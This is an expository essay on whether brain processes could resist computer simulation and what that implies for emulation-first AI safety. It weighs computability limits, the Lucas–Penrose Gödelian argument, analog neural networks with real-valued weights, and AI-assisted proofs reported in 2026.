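# Could anything in the brain resist computer simulation, and what would follow for plans to make AI safer through brain emulation

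## What it would mean for a brain process to resist simulation

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap whose definitions researchers still use, describes scanning a particular brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has come close to doing this with a human brain. Researchers want to do it to better understand perception and memory and to test psychiatric treatments faster, among other reasons. Some people also want it because they worry about advanced AI.

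Supporters of brain emulation as a route to safer AI hope that a copied human would keep human values. Engineers who train an AI system from scratch have to instil the values they want and then find out whether they succeeded, whereas a working copy of a decent person would, on this view, have those values from the start. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) briefly mentions this hope as one motive for the field. The emulation-first strategy is to develop whole brain emulation before other forms of superhuman AI, for the sake of safety. It assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever in a brain makes a person think and act as they do. If a computer can't reproduce some brain process that matters for this, the strategy fails regardless of its merits as policy.

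### Simulation and emulation

Following Sandberg and Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", terms that much of the literature uses interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causal steps at a chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

Sandberg and Bostrom also put this in symbols. Suppose a system has a state x(t) at time t, receives an input I, and moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its output is a function of its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it meets these conditions and F is the same rule as f, except for a possible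 one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. A true emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the stored memory or report that there is none. The model can't do this because the diary holds far less information than is needed to work out the state of the writer's brain. This difference is close to decisive for the emulation-first strategy, because a model that repeats a person's stated values without the brain processes that produced them gives little assurance about what it would do in a situation the person never wrote about.

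Computer scientists and physicists often use "simulate" more broadly, to mean any calculation that tracks how a system changes. Emulation is a demanding kind of simulation, so a process that can't be simulated in this broad sense can't be emulated either.

### Levels of detail

No emulation would copy everything, so its builders have to choose a level of detail. That level determines what they must measure and how much computing power they need.

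| Level | What the model tracks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Average activity of groups of neurons, and the connections between groups | Individual impulses |
| Neuron | When each neuron fires, and the strength of each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) | The neuron's shape and internal chemistry |
| Compartment | Voltages, currents and ion channels in separate stretches of each neuron | Most of the cell's chemistry |
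| Molecule | Concentrations of proteins and other molecules or, at the finest grain, their positions | Quantum effects |

The simplest models at the neuron level use point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the whole range of detail more finely, into eleven levels that run down to quantum interactions. At the May 2007 Oxford workshop behind their roadmap, an informal poll of a few experts put the necessary level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two participants thought that emulations might have to track the states and locations of protein complexes, at least at first. Later work has not settled the matter. Zanichelli and colleagues call it a strictly empirical question, and list glial cells (brain cells other than neurons), hormones and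 the diffusion of signalling molecules among the things that might prove necessary.

The hope of emulating a brain without simulating individual atoms depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, where fine detail makes no difference to what happens on a larger scale. For example, an engineer can predict what a program will do from the ones and zeros in a computer chip, without following the electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, predicting the large eddies requires following the small ones too. If brains have scale separation at some level, emulators can ignore the detail below it. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

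Given a suitable level of detail, the builders of an emulation would need an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but not a theory of how these produce intelligence. If the emulation is to learn as a person does, the rules must also cover the slower changes that experience makes in neurons and synapses.

### What no computer can compute

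In 1936, Alan Turing supplied the standard definition of what computers can do. Copeland's *The Broad Conception of Computation* describes a Turing machine as an idealised device with a read/write head and an unlimited paper tape, each square of which holds one symbol. The machine can read the symbol under the head, write a new one, move the tape one square left or right, change its internal state, and halt. Its program is a finite list of instructions such as "in state 3, on seeing a 1, write a 0, go into state 5 and move left". This simple device can compute anything that a commercial supercomputer can. Turing also showed that a single universal machine can run any other machine's program by reading it from the tape. A task is Turing-computable if a Turing machine program can carry it out.

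There are some tasks that no program can do. The best-known is the halting problem, which the logician Martin Davis formulated in the 1950s. The task is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever. Running the program and waiting cannot always settle the question, because a program that has run for a century may still halt the next day. If some program H could always give the right answer, a programmer could use it to write a second program, D. D would take the text of any program and use H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D would then run for ever if H's answer was "halts", and halt if H's answer was "runs for ever". When given its own text, D would do the opposite of what H predicted, so H would be wrong about D. Therefore no such H can exist.

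Any process that produced results that no Turing machine can produce would count as hypercomputation, and such processes are easy to design on paper. One example, from Copeland's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997), is a machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. It completes infinitely many steps in two moments, so it can settle any case of the halting problem by running the program. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but Copeland holds that nothing currently known rules out the brain being some kind of hypercomputer.

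### A thesis about procedures and a thesis about nature

The Church–Turing thesis does not establish that a computer can simulate a brain, though philosophers have sometimes written as if Turing's work had settled the question. John Searle, for example, claimed in 1992 that a positive answer follows trivially from "Church's thesis". The thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in the mid-1930s, is that a Turing machine can reach any result a human clerk can reach with paper and pencil by following a finite list of exact instructions and using no insight. The case for this is very strong, but it rests on what clerks do when they calculate, so it doesn't show that a Turing machine can reproduce what a neuron does. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, likewise finds that arguments from the thesis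 to the conclusion that the mind works by computation are unsound.

The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that bears on brains. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram published versions of it separately in 1985. Copeland and Shagrir (2019) state it in *The Church-Turing Thesis* as follows: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The definition includes a degree of accuracy because most physical theories let quantities such as position and voltage vary continuously, and a machine that works on finite strings of symbols cannot hold an arbitrary real number exactly, only approximate it as closely as its user asks.

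This thesis is a claim about nature, so physical evidence could refute it. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the three-dimensional wave equation can lead from computable starting conditions to uncomputable behaviour, though whether such starting conditions are physically possible remains open. Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence against even a stronger version of the thesis in the actual universe, but they think nobody yet knows whether it is true.

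Brain emulation does not require the physical thesis to be true in full. Sandberg and Bostrom assume only that brain activity is Turing-computable or, failing that, that its uncomputable aspects have no functionally relevant effect on behaviour. An uncomputable process in some exotic material would refute the physical thesis without affecting their project. Emulation also does not require every question about a brain to have a computable answer. Copeland and Shagrir point out that one Turing machine can reproduce every step another takes, even though no program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt. Similarly, an emulator has to repeatedly work out the brain's next state from its present one, but does not have to predict where the sequence leads.

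Whether the brain is a computer is a separate dispute. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, argues that it is, and probably an analog one. An analog computer represents a quantity by the size of a physical property, such as a neuron's firing rate, rather than by digits. Digital machines can approximate analog ones, so this view poses no special difficulty for emulation. The opposite view poses none either, because forecasters simulate storms every day, and storms are not computers.

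### Constant exchange with the world

Some writers object that a Turing machine is the wrong model for a brain because it takes its input at the start, computes, and halts, whereas a brain receives signals all the time and its actions alter what it senses next. Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin argued on these grounds that interactive systems go beyond Turing machines. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope*, make a weaker claim. They argue that interaction, concurrency (many processes running at once) and real-time operation lie outside the scope of the original Church-Turing thesis, and that cognitive science needs richer formalisms to describe them.

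That may be sound advice for cognitive scientists, but it does not identify anything that a computer cannot reproduce. Petters and Jung list seven such features and state that none of them changes what is Turing-computable. An emulator can handle interaction by running a loop. At each tick, the program combines the latest sensory input with the stored state, computes the next state and the output, and sends the output to a real or simulated body, whose movements shape the next input. The rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) allows for new input at every step. In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson compares the objection to a complaint that Turing machines cannot toast bread, and replies that a Turing machine connected to a toaster can easily run the toaster's logic. The blog Computational Complexity (2003) similarly stated that Turing machines can simulate all of the newer interactive and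 networked models.

Speed is the one real requirement that remains from the objection. The Turing machine model sets no time limit on a computation, but to catch a ball, an emulated brain controlling a body would have to compute each movement before the ball arrives. Whether it could do so depends on the available computing power.

### Four kinds of resistance

A brain process could resist simulation by being uncomputable. No program could then approximate it closely enough, no matter how long the program ran or how fast the hardware was.

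A process could also be intractable, meaning that it is computable in principle but would need more time, memory or energy than anyone could supply. For example, checking by truth table whether a logical formula holds in every case requires one row for each combination of true and false. A formula with 300 variables needs 2^300 rows, or about 10^90, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The physical Church–Turing thesis doesn't rule out intractable processes, since it sets no limit on the time, memory or energy a computation needs. Quantum effects are a particular concern. Peter Shor's algorithm lets a quantum computer factor large numbers much faster than the best conventional method that Copeland and Shagrir could point to in 2019. A brain that exploited similar effects might be computable but still impractical to simulate on conventional hardware.

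Even a process that is well understood and needs little computing power to simulate may depend on a state that nobody can measure. The emulator would then apply the right rule to the wrong starting values. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that at the quantum level the main obstacle may be physical limits on scanning, more than a shortage of computing power. They distinguish an emulation with the full range of typical human behaviour and learning from an emulation of one individual, with most of that individual's memories and skills. Missing measurements might prevent the second kind but not the first, which would seriously weaken a safety strategy that depends on choosing whose values to copy.

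The remaining possibility is that a computer could copy everything a process does without reproducing the experience that goes with it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that can fill a person's social role from one that has subjective mental states. They think the first requires no strong metaphysical assumptions, but the second requires that the same mental state can arise in different physical materials. No behavioural test could detect the missing experience, because the behaviour is assumed to be the same.

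### Three questions for every candidate

Leaving experience aside, a proposed obstacle has to pass three tests before it threatens emulation. The answers must be yes, yes and no.

*Does the process occur in brains?* Many of the systems that could in theory compute more than a Turing machine could not exist in a brain. István Németi and colleagues, for instance, have described a way to solve the halting problem with a slowly rotating black hole. A computer stays on Earth and runs the program, for ever if need be, while an observer falls towards the hole. Gravity slows the observer's clock so much, relative to the computer's, that even an endless run fits into a finite stretch of the observer's time. They maintain that the scheme is consistent with accepted physics, but it has no bearing on neurons.

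*Does it affect thought or behaviour above the noise floor?* The noise floor is the level of random variation in a brain below which finer detail cannot reliably affect what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that if an emulation's errors stay below this level, the result is practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done. But even a small process can be above the floor, since they cite experiments in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions.

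*Can a computer reproduce it to the accuracy needed?* A simulation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. A researcher whom MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) interviewed about the roadmap's assumptions compared this to digital audio, which never captures a sound wave to infinite precision but still captures what listeners care about. No general theorem determines how close an approximation can get. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, that depends on the system's dynamics, how much scientists know about them, the simplifications and numerical methods they use, and their computing resources.

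## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines

The best-known argument that human thought is uncomputable starts from a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that the theorem rules out any mechanical model of the mind. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* says that if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human being, even in principle. A successful brain emulation would be such a machine. Most logicians and philosophers who have studied the argument think it fails, but they disagree about where.

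### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of an exact language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are explicit enough that a computer can check whether a sequence of formulas is a proof. The standard system for whole-number arithmetic, Peano Arithmetic, has axioms such as "zero does not come directly after any number". A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic is complete.

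Gödel constructed a sentence that a given system F cannot prove. He began by assigning a number to every formula and every proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so the statement "F has a proof of formula number n", written Prov(n), becomes a claim about numbers that F's own language can express.

The next step is to make a sentence refer to itself. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, does this with a function called diag. Its input is the number of a formula with a blank in it, and its output is the number of the sentence that results from putting the formula's own number in the blank. Take the formula "not Prov(diag(x))", where x marks the blank, and suppose that its number is k. Filling the blank with k gives the sentence G:

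G = not Prov(diag(k))

By the definition of diag, diag(k) is the number of G itself. So G is true exactly when F has no proof of G.

Suppose F proved G. F can carry out any particular finite calculation, including the check of that proof, so it would also prove Prov(diag(k)), which contradicts G. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, so G is true. Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency to show that F cannot prove the negation of G either. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption by choosing a different sentence (Koellner 2018, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*).

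Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, but F can prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G is true". A stronger system can sometimes prove that F is consistent, and therefore that G is true. Second-order arithmetic, which deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers, proves that Peano Arithmetic is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. Third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on without end.

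### Lucas's argument

Lucas's reasoning runs as follows.

1. A machine works by a finite set of definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that models the mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence G that this machine cannot produce as true.
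4. A human mind, standing outside the system, can see that G is true.
5. The mind can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas presents this as a game against a mechanist, someone who holds that the mind is a machine. The mechanist specifies a machine, and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged machine has its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a built-in routine for adding Gödel sentences one after another follows a finite rule, so it too has a sentence it cannot prove.

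Turing had already objected that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all machines at once. Lucas replied that this doesn't matter, because the mechanist needs a single machine that matches the mind, and every candidate fails. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looked back on his paper and admitted that Turing's theorem was easier to prove and applied directly to Turing machines. But he said Gödel's theorem gave him something more, because its proof supplies a particular sentence that a person can recognise as true.

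Critics have also questioned the first premise. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that would adopt unproved conjectures as provisional axioms and drop any that led to contradictions. Lucas answered that such a machine must choose its conjectures either at random, in which case it would not look intelligent, or by a rule, in which case Gödel's method applies to the rule. Most of the later debate has concerned the fourth premise.

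### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional too. To know that G is true when the machine cannot prove it, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

Koellner illustrates how hard it can be to know whether a formal system is consistent. His example is Peano Arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, added as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain endless calculation never turns up a counterexample. If a counterexample existed, it could be verified in Peano Arithmetic, and the enlarged system would contradict itself. So the system is consistent if and only if the Riemann hypothesis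 is true. Nobody knew whether it was true when Koellner wrote, but mathematicians found out in November 2026 from a computer-checked proof 17 million lines long.

Lucas and Penrose could answer that they are concerned with what an ideal mind could find out in principle, not with what anyone happens to know. But an ideal mind that could tell whether any given formal system is consistent would already have a power that no Turing machine has. Koellner points out that an argument meant to establish such a power cannot assume it.

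Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones. In standard logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes rather than settled policy. People withdraw one of two conflicting claims when they notice the conflict, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He held that the second incompleteness theorem only prevents a mind from proving its own consistency formally from within. A person can still give informal reasons for believing that they are consistent, and can resolve to remove any inconsistency they find.

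This reply holds people and machines to different standards. Lucas concedes that naive set theory, which seemed to be common sense, turned out to be inconsistent, and that arithmetic conceivably could too. So people have only well-founded confidence that their mathematics is consistent. Gödel's theorem would not prevent a machine from also reporting, with reasons but without proof, that it is probably consistent.

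Human error is nevertheless a weak reason to reject the whole argument. Penrose (1996), replying to critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, accepts that mathematicians make mistakes but says that they can correct them, and he warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would be undermined too. Chalmers, although a critic, grants that people may have an underlying competence that is sound, meaning that it yields only truths. He observes that if human unsoundness were the argument's only fault, no sound system could ever match human arithmetic, which he finds implausible.

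### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in his 1951 Gibbs lecture. He argued that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle, or both.

Suppose that the statements an ideal human mind could prove are exactly the theorems of some formal system. If the mind proves only truths, the system is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem there is some true statement that the system cannot prove. The mind cannot prove that statement either, and it cannot prove the negation, which is false, so no human proof could settle whether the statement is true.

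Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he didn't think he had proved it. Koellner quotes him describing the brain as, to all appearances, a finite machine made of neurons and their connections. So if the mind surpasses every machine, Gödel thought, its workings seemingly can't be reduced to those of the brain. On that view, an engineer might successfully emulate a brain and still not reproduce the mind.

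### A machine that cannot identify its own program

Gödel's conclusion is compatible with the mind being a machine that cannot prove its own program correct. Gödel noted this himself, and Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility in an influential 1967 criticism of Lucas. If a program F produced exactly the mathematics that people can prove, people might not know which program F was, or they might have its text but be unable to establish that it was sound. Either way, they could not conclude that F's Gödel sentence was true.

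Koellner makes this precise with a formal system called EAT, which has axioms for arithmetic, for truth, and for what an idealised human mind can prove. The axioms make strong assumptions in Lucas's favour. The idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. It proves only truths, and whenever it has proved something, it can prove that it has. William Reinhardt showed that Gödel's either/or conclusion is a theorem of this system, so on these assumptions Gödel was justified in calling it mathematically established.

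Reinhardt also showed that EAT is consistent with the idealised mind being a Turing machine, and Timothy Carlson later proved that it is even consistent with the mind knowing that it is one. EAT only rules out the mind knowing which Turing machine it is. Similarly, someone can know that one of the tickets in a lottery will win without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose overlooked this difference. Since EAT appears to include everything they assume, he concludes that no argument from those assumptions can establish that the mind is not a machine.

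A mathematician whose brain had been emulated could read the emulation's program and learn that it reasoned as she did. Chalmers points out that she would have learned this from scanners and eyesight, which F does not supply, so there would be no contradiction if the discovery let her prove something that F could not prove unaided. She would also have little hope of proving that the program was sound, because it might be as complicated as a brain.

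### Penrose's attempts to close the gap

*The Emperor's New Mind* gave essentially Lucas's argument. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose stated the conclusion more carefully, claiming that mathematicians do not ascertain truth using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this claim, and Koellner proves a version of it in EAT. Penrose then had to rule out the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm that nobody could know to be sound.

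Penrose argued that any algorithm capturing mathematicians' reasoning would amount to a set of axioms and rules of inference. Mathematicians would find each axiom obviously true and would not rely on rules they considered dubious, so they could tell that the whole system was sound. Chalmers replies that the program might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually returns "yes" or "no". A theorem by William Craig guarantees that some system of axioms and rules gives the same results, but its rules could be as complex as the original program, and nobody could see at a glance that they were valid.

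In 1996 Penrose granted that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible but called it far-fetched. He found it hard to see how natural selection, or people deliberately building an AI, could have produced a program able to handle advanced set theory, which played no part in the survival of early humans. He thought selection had favoured a general capacity for understanding. This is plausible, but it helps his case only if general understanding is uncomputable, which is the point in dispute.

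*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a more ingenious argument, which does not require anyone to inspect F and judge it sound. Chalmers thought that most commentators had missed it. In outline, a mathematician reasons:

1. Suppose that F captures every method by which I can establish mathematical truths beyond doubt. For short, "I am F".
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F together with the statement "I am F". On the present supposition that statement is true, so F′ is sound as well.
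3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is meant to include everything I can derive in this way.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F may be.

Chalmers argues that the fault lies in the assumption that the mathematician knows her methods are sound. He shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines. His argument applies to any reasoner who is certain of her own consistency, knows that she draws the obvious consequences of her beliefs, and knows what she believes. The diag construction gives a sentence G that is true exactly when she does not believe G. If she believed G, she would believe that she believed it, but she would also infer from G that she did not, so her beliefs would be inconsistent.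 She can follow this reasoning herself, and since she is certain that she is consistent, she concludes that she does not believe G. That conclusion is equivalent to G, so she now believes G, and her beliefs are inconsistent.

Penrose blamed his contradiction on the supposition that F captures the mathematician's reasoning, but a similar contradiction arises without that supposition, even if the reasoner is not a computer. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt. He credits Daryl McCullough with suggesting the central reasoning.

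Penrose answered by restricting the subject matter to what he calls P-sentences, which state that a specified computation never halts. He imagines a reasoner who judges every P-sentence correctly. She can trust her own verdicts without contradiction because the troublesome sentence G is not a P-sentence, so she never has to judge it. The example shows that trusting one's own methods can be coherent, but this reasoner has powers that no Turing machine has. For a reasoner who is a machine, "this program never outputs G" is itself a P-sentence, so the restriction does not exclude G. Penrose takes the difference as evidence that mathematicians are not machines. That follows only if mathematicians know for certain that their own reasoning is sound, which a mechanist can deny.

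Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examines the "I am F" argument formally. The argument requires a notion of truth that applies to sentences which themselves mention truth, and a similarly unrestricted notion of what the mind can prove. Gödel had expected that a satisfactory theory of such notions would yield a proof that the mind is not a machine. In Koellner's theory, DTK, Gödel's either/or conclusion is provable, but Penrose's argument is invalid. DTK can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind surpasses every machine or the claim that some problems are beyond human proof. Koellner finds that strengthening the principles about provability does not change these results, and he gives reasons to doubt that another plausible theory of truth would change them. Penrose has continued to defend the argument, including in a 2006 lecture published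 in 2011.

### What a successful argument would show

If some repaired version of the argument worked, it would show that no computer could match an idealised mathematician, with unlimited time and no lapses of attention, on every question of arithmetic. Koellner stresses that the debate leaves out actual human minds, creativity, love and judgements about what is right.

An emulation has to copy an actual person. A real mathematician states only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. Penrose acknowledges that it may seem reasonable to suppose that the mathematical community is computational even though the ideal it strives for is not. He then asks how computational beings could recognise that ideal well enough to use it to correct their errors. One possible answer is that they recognise it imperfectly, by checking one another's work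 and revising their axioms when something goes wrong.

The argument also doesn't identify what in the brain would resist simulation. To block emulation, a process would have to occur in brains, affect behaviour above the noise floor and be impossible for any computer to reproduce. Lucas and Penrose argue that some such process must exist, but Gödel's theorem doesn't indicate where to look for it. Penrose looked in quantum physics, and that proposal needs its own evidence. Chalmers thinks that without the Gödelian arguments there is little reason to believe that physics is uncomputable, although Penrose says he has other grounds for his physical and biological ideas.

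### Machine mathematics in 2026

Lucas expected machines to outdo people at many particular tasks, and he never denied that they could be good at mathematics. In 2026 they began to settle famous open problems. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list an AI disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, OpenAI's solution in September of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and hundreds more OpenAI results in October.

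On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after comparing its conclusion with the accepted statement of the hypothesis and running the proof through several independent checkers.

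Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays an account of months of expert-guided work with Claude on the proof, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a machine can do without expert guidance.

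None of this refutes the logical argument. A theorem with a Lean proof is provable in a formal system, and Lucas and Penrose claimed only that each such system misses something. The results do weaken the case that mathematicians have an uncomputable faculty, because if research at this level needed one, computers without it should have failed. Penrose's doubt that anyone could construct a sufficiently sophisticated algorithm also looks weaker, since these AI systems acquired their abilities through training and not from a list of axioms that their makers had judged sound. They may still fall short of the algorithm he had in mind, which would have to produce every P-sentence that people could ever establish.

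Checking the Riemann proof also involved a kind of step that Lucas thought only minds could take. For two of the checkers, there is a formal proof, assuming set theory, that the program will never accept an invalid argument. One formal system is used to show from outside that another is sound, much as second-order arithmetic can be used to show that Peano Arithmetic is sound. The guarantee depends on set theory being consistent, which mathematicians also have to assume.

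A defender of Penrose might reply that the machines find proofs without understanding them. De Toffoli and Duede make a related complaint, though not in defence of Penrose. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not met this standard. Alpöge has explained that written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so the complaint has some force as a point about mathematics. But it does not support the Gödelian argument, which concerns the statements that a mind or a machine can establish as true. If a machine could establish every statement that a person can, Lucas's fourth premise would be false even if the machine understood none of them.

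## Infinitely precise values, noise and chaos

An argument from precision, unlike the argument from Gödel's theorem, is based on something specific in the brain. Physiologists describe a neuron's voltage and a synapse's strength as varying continuously, but a digital computer stores every number to a limited number of digits. In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag proved that a simple neural network could compute functions that no Turing machine can if its connection strengths were infinitely precise.

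### An answer table inside a number

The network that Siegelmann and Sontag (1993), in *Analog computation Via Neural Networks*, describe has a fixed, finite number of artificial neurons. At each tick, neuron i updates its activity by the rule

x_i(t+1) = σ( Σ_j a_ij x_j(t) + Σ_j b_ij u_j(t) + c_i )

Here x_j(t) is the activity of neuron j and u_j(t) is an external input. The constants a, b and c are the network's weights, which represent synaptic strengths. The function σ keeps activity between 0 and 1 by setting any lower value to 0 and any higher value to 1.

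What the network can compute depends on its weights. If they are all rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), it can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, showed that about 1,000 such neurons are enough for a universal machine. If the weights can be any real numbers, then for every yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, including the halting problem, some network can answer it, although most questions take exponentially long. Such a network needs only one real-valued weight of the right kind, and the rest can be rational.

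That weight works as a table of answers. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let w be a number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n eventually halts and 0 if it runs for ever. To read the digits, double w. If the result is 1 or more, the first digit is 1, and the reader subtracts 1 before doubling again. Otherwise the digit is 0. Suppose that w begins 0.1011 in binary, which is 0.6875 in decimal if the later digits are ignored:

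| Digit | Value | Doubled | Digit read | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.6875 | 1.375 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2nd | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3rd | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4th | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

So programs 1, 3 and 4 halt, and program 2 does not. But each doubling also doubles any error in the stored value. After n doublings the error is 2^n times its original size, so reading n digits requires a precision of about 2^-n. Reading ten digits requires a precision of about one part in a thousand, and reading a hundred requires about one part in 10^30.

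Siegelmann and Sontag's own construction is more efficient. Their special weight encodes in base 9 a series of logic circuits, one for each input length. They use only even digits, which leaves gaps between the permitted values, so the network can read the next digit without having to distinguish almost equal numbers. The allowable error in the weight still shrinks ninefold with each additional digit.

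They also proved that during the first T ticks, only a number of digits of each weight proportional to T can affect the result. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, presents this as a weak kind of robustness, since small enough errors do no harm. It also helps an emulator. A brain that ticked a thousand times a second for 80 years would go through about 2.5 trillion ticks, so a computer could reproduce its whole life from a very long but finite list of digits. The emulator's problem would be measuring those digits.

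### Where the digits would come from

The logician Martin Davis objected that Siegelmann's networks produce uncomputable answers only because someone has put an uncomputable number into them. Whoever set w in the example must already have known which programs halt. *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind* (Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz, 2006) credits Davis with observing that irrational weights a program can calculate, such as the square root of 2, make the networks no more powerful than rational weights do.

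Siegelmann answers that nature can use exact values without anyone programming them in. The planets move according to the exact strength of gravity, whether or not anyone can measure it, and she holds that the chemical and physical processes in neurons likewise depend on exact real values. She adds that a brain need not start with every digit of these values, because it could learn more of them over time.

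A weight picked at random from an interval would almost certainly be uncomputable, because there are far fewer programs than real numbers. But its digits would also be random, which would make them useless as a table of answers. To gain anything, a brain would need one of the exceptional numbers whose digits encode the solution to a problem. Lokhorst (2000), in *Why I Am Not a Super Turing Machine*, points out that the human genome cannot specify such a number because it contains a finite amount of information. Learning doesn't obviously help, since a lifetime of experience also supplies a finite amount. Lokhorst argues that if the digits came from physics or chemistry instead, it is hard to see why only human brains would have access to them.

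Lokhorst also cites the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a region of given size and energy can hold. For a brain of 1.4 kilograms with a radius of 7 centimetres, his formula gives about 2.5 × 10^42 bits. No computer could store that much, so the bound doesn't help emulators in practice, but it does rule out an infinite table.

Davis (2006), in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, argues that nobody could verify a hypercomputer from its output, because any finite series of answers is the beginning of infinitely many computable sequences as well as uncomputable ones. Cooper (2006), in *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*, thinks Davis is too confident that hypercomputation is a dead end, and hopes that a better understanding of natural processes will settle the matter. Even if Cooper is right, a record of everything a person does in a lifetime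 would be finite, so some program would match it, though knowing that the program exists doesn't help anyone find it.

### Uncomputable waves

The strongest mathematical support for uncomputable physics is Pour-El and Richards's result about the wave equation. If a spherical wave starts at rest, with height f(r) at distance r from the centre, and travels at speed 1, its height at the centre at time t is f(t) + t f′(t), where f′ is the slope of f. Very low ripples can be very steep, so a computer may be able to calculate f to any accuracy but not its slope. Pour-El and Richards chose a starting wave with a computable height but an uncomputable slope, so when the wave converges on the centre, its height there is uncomputable.

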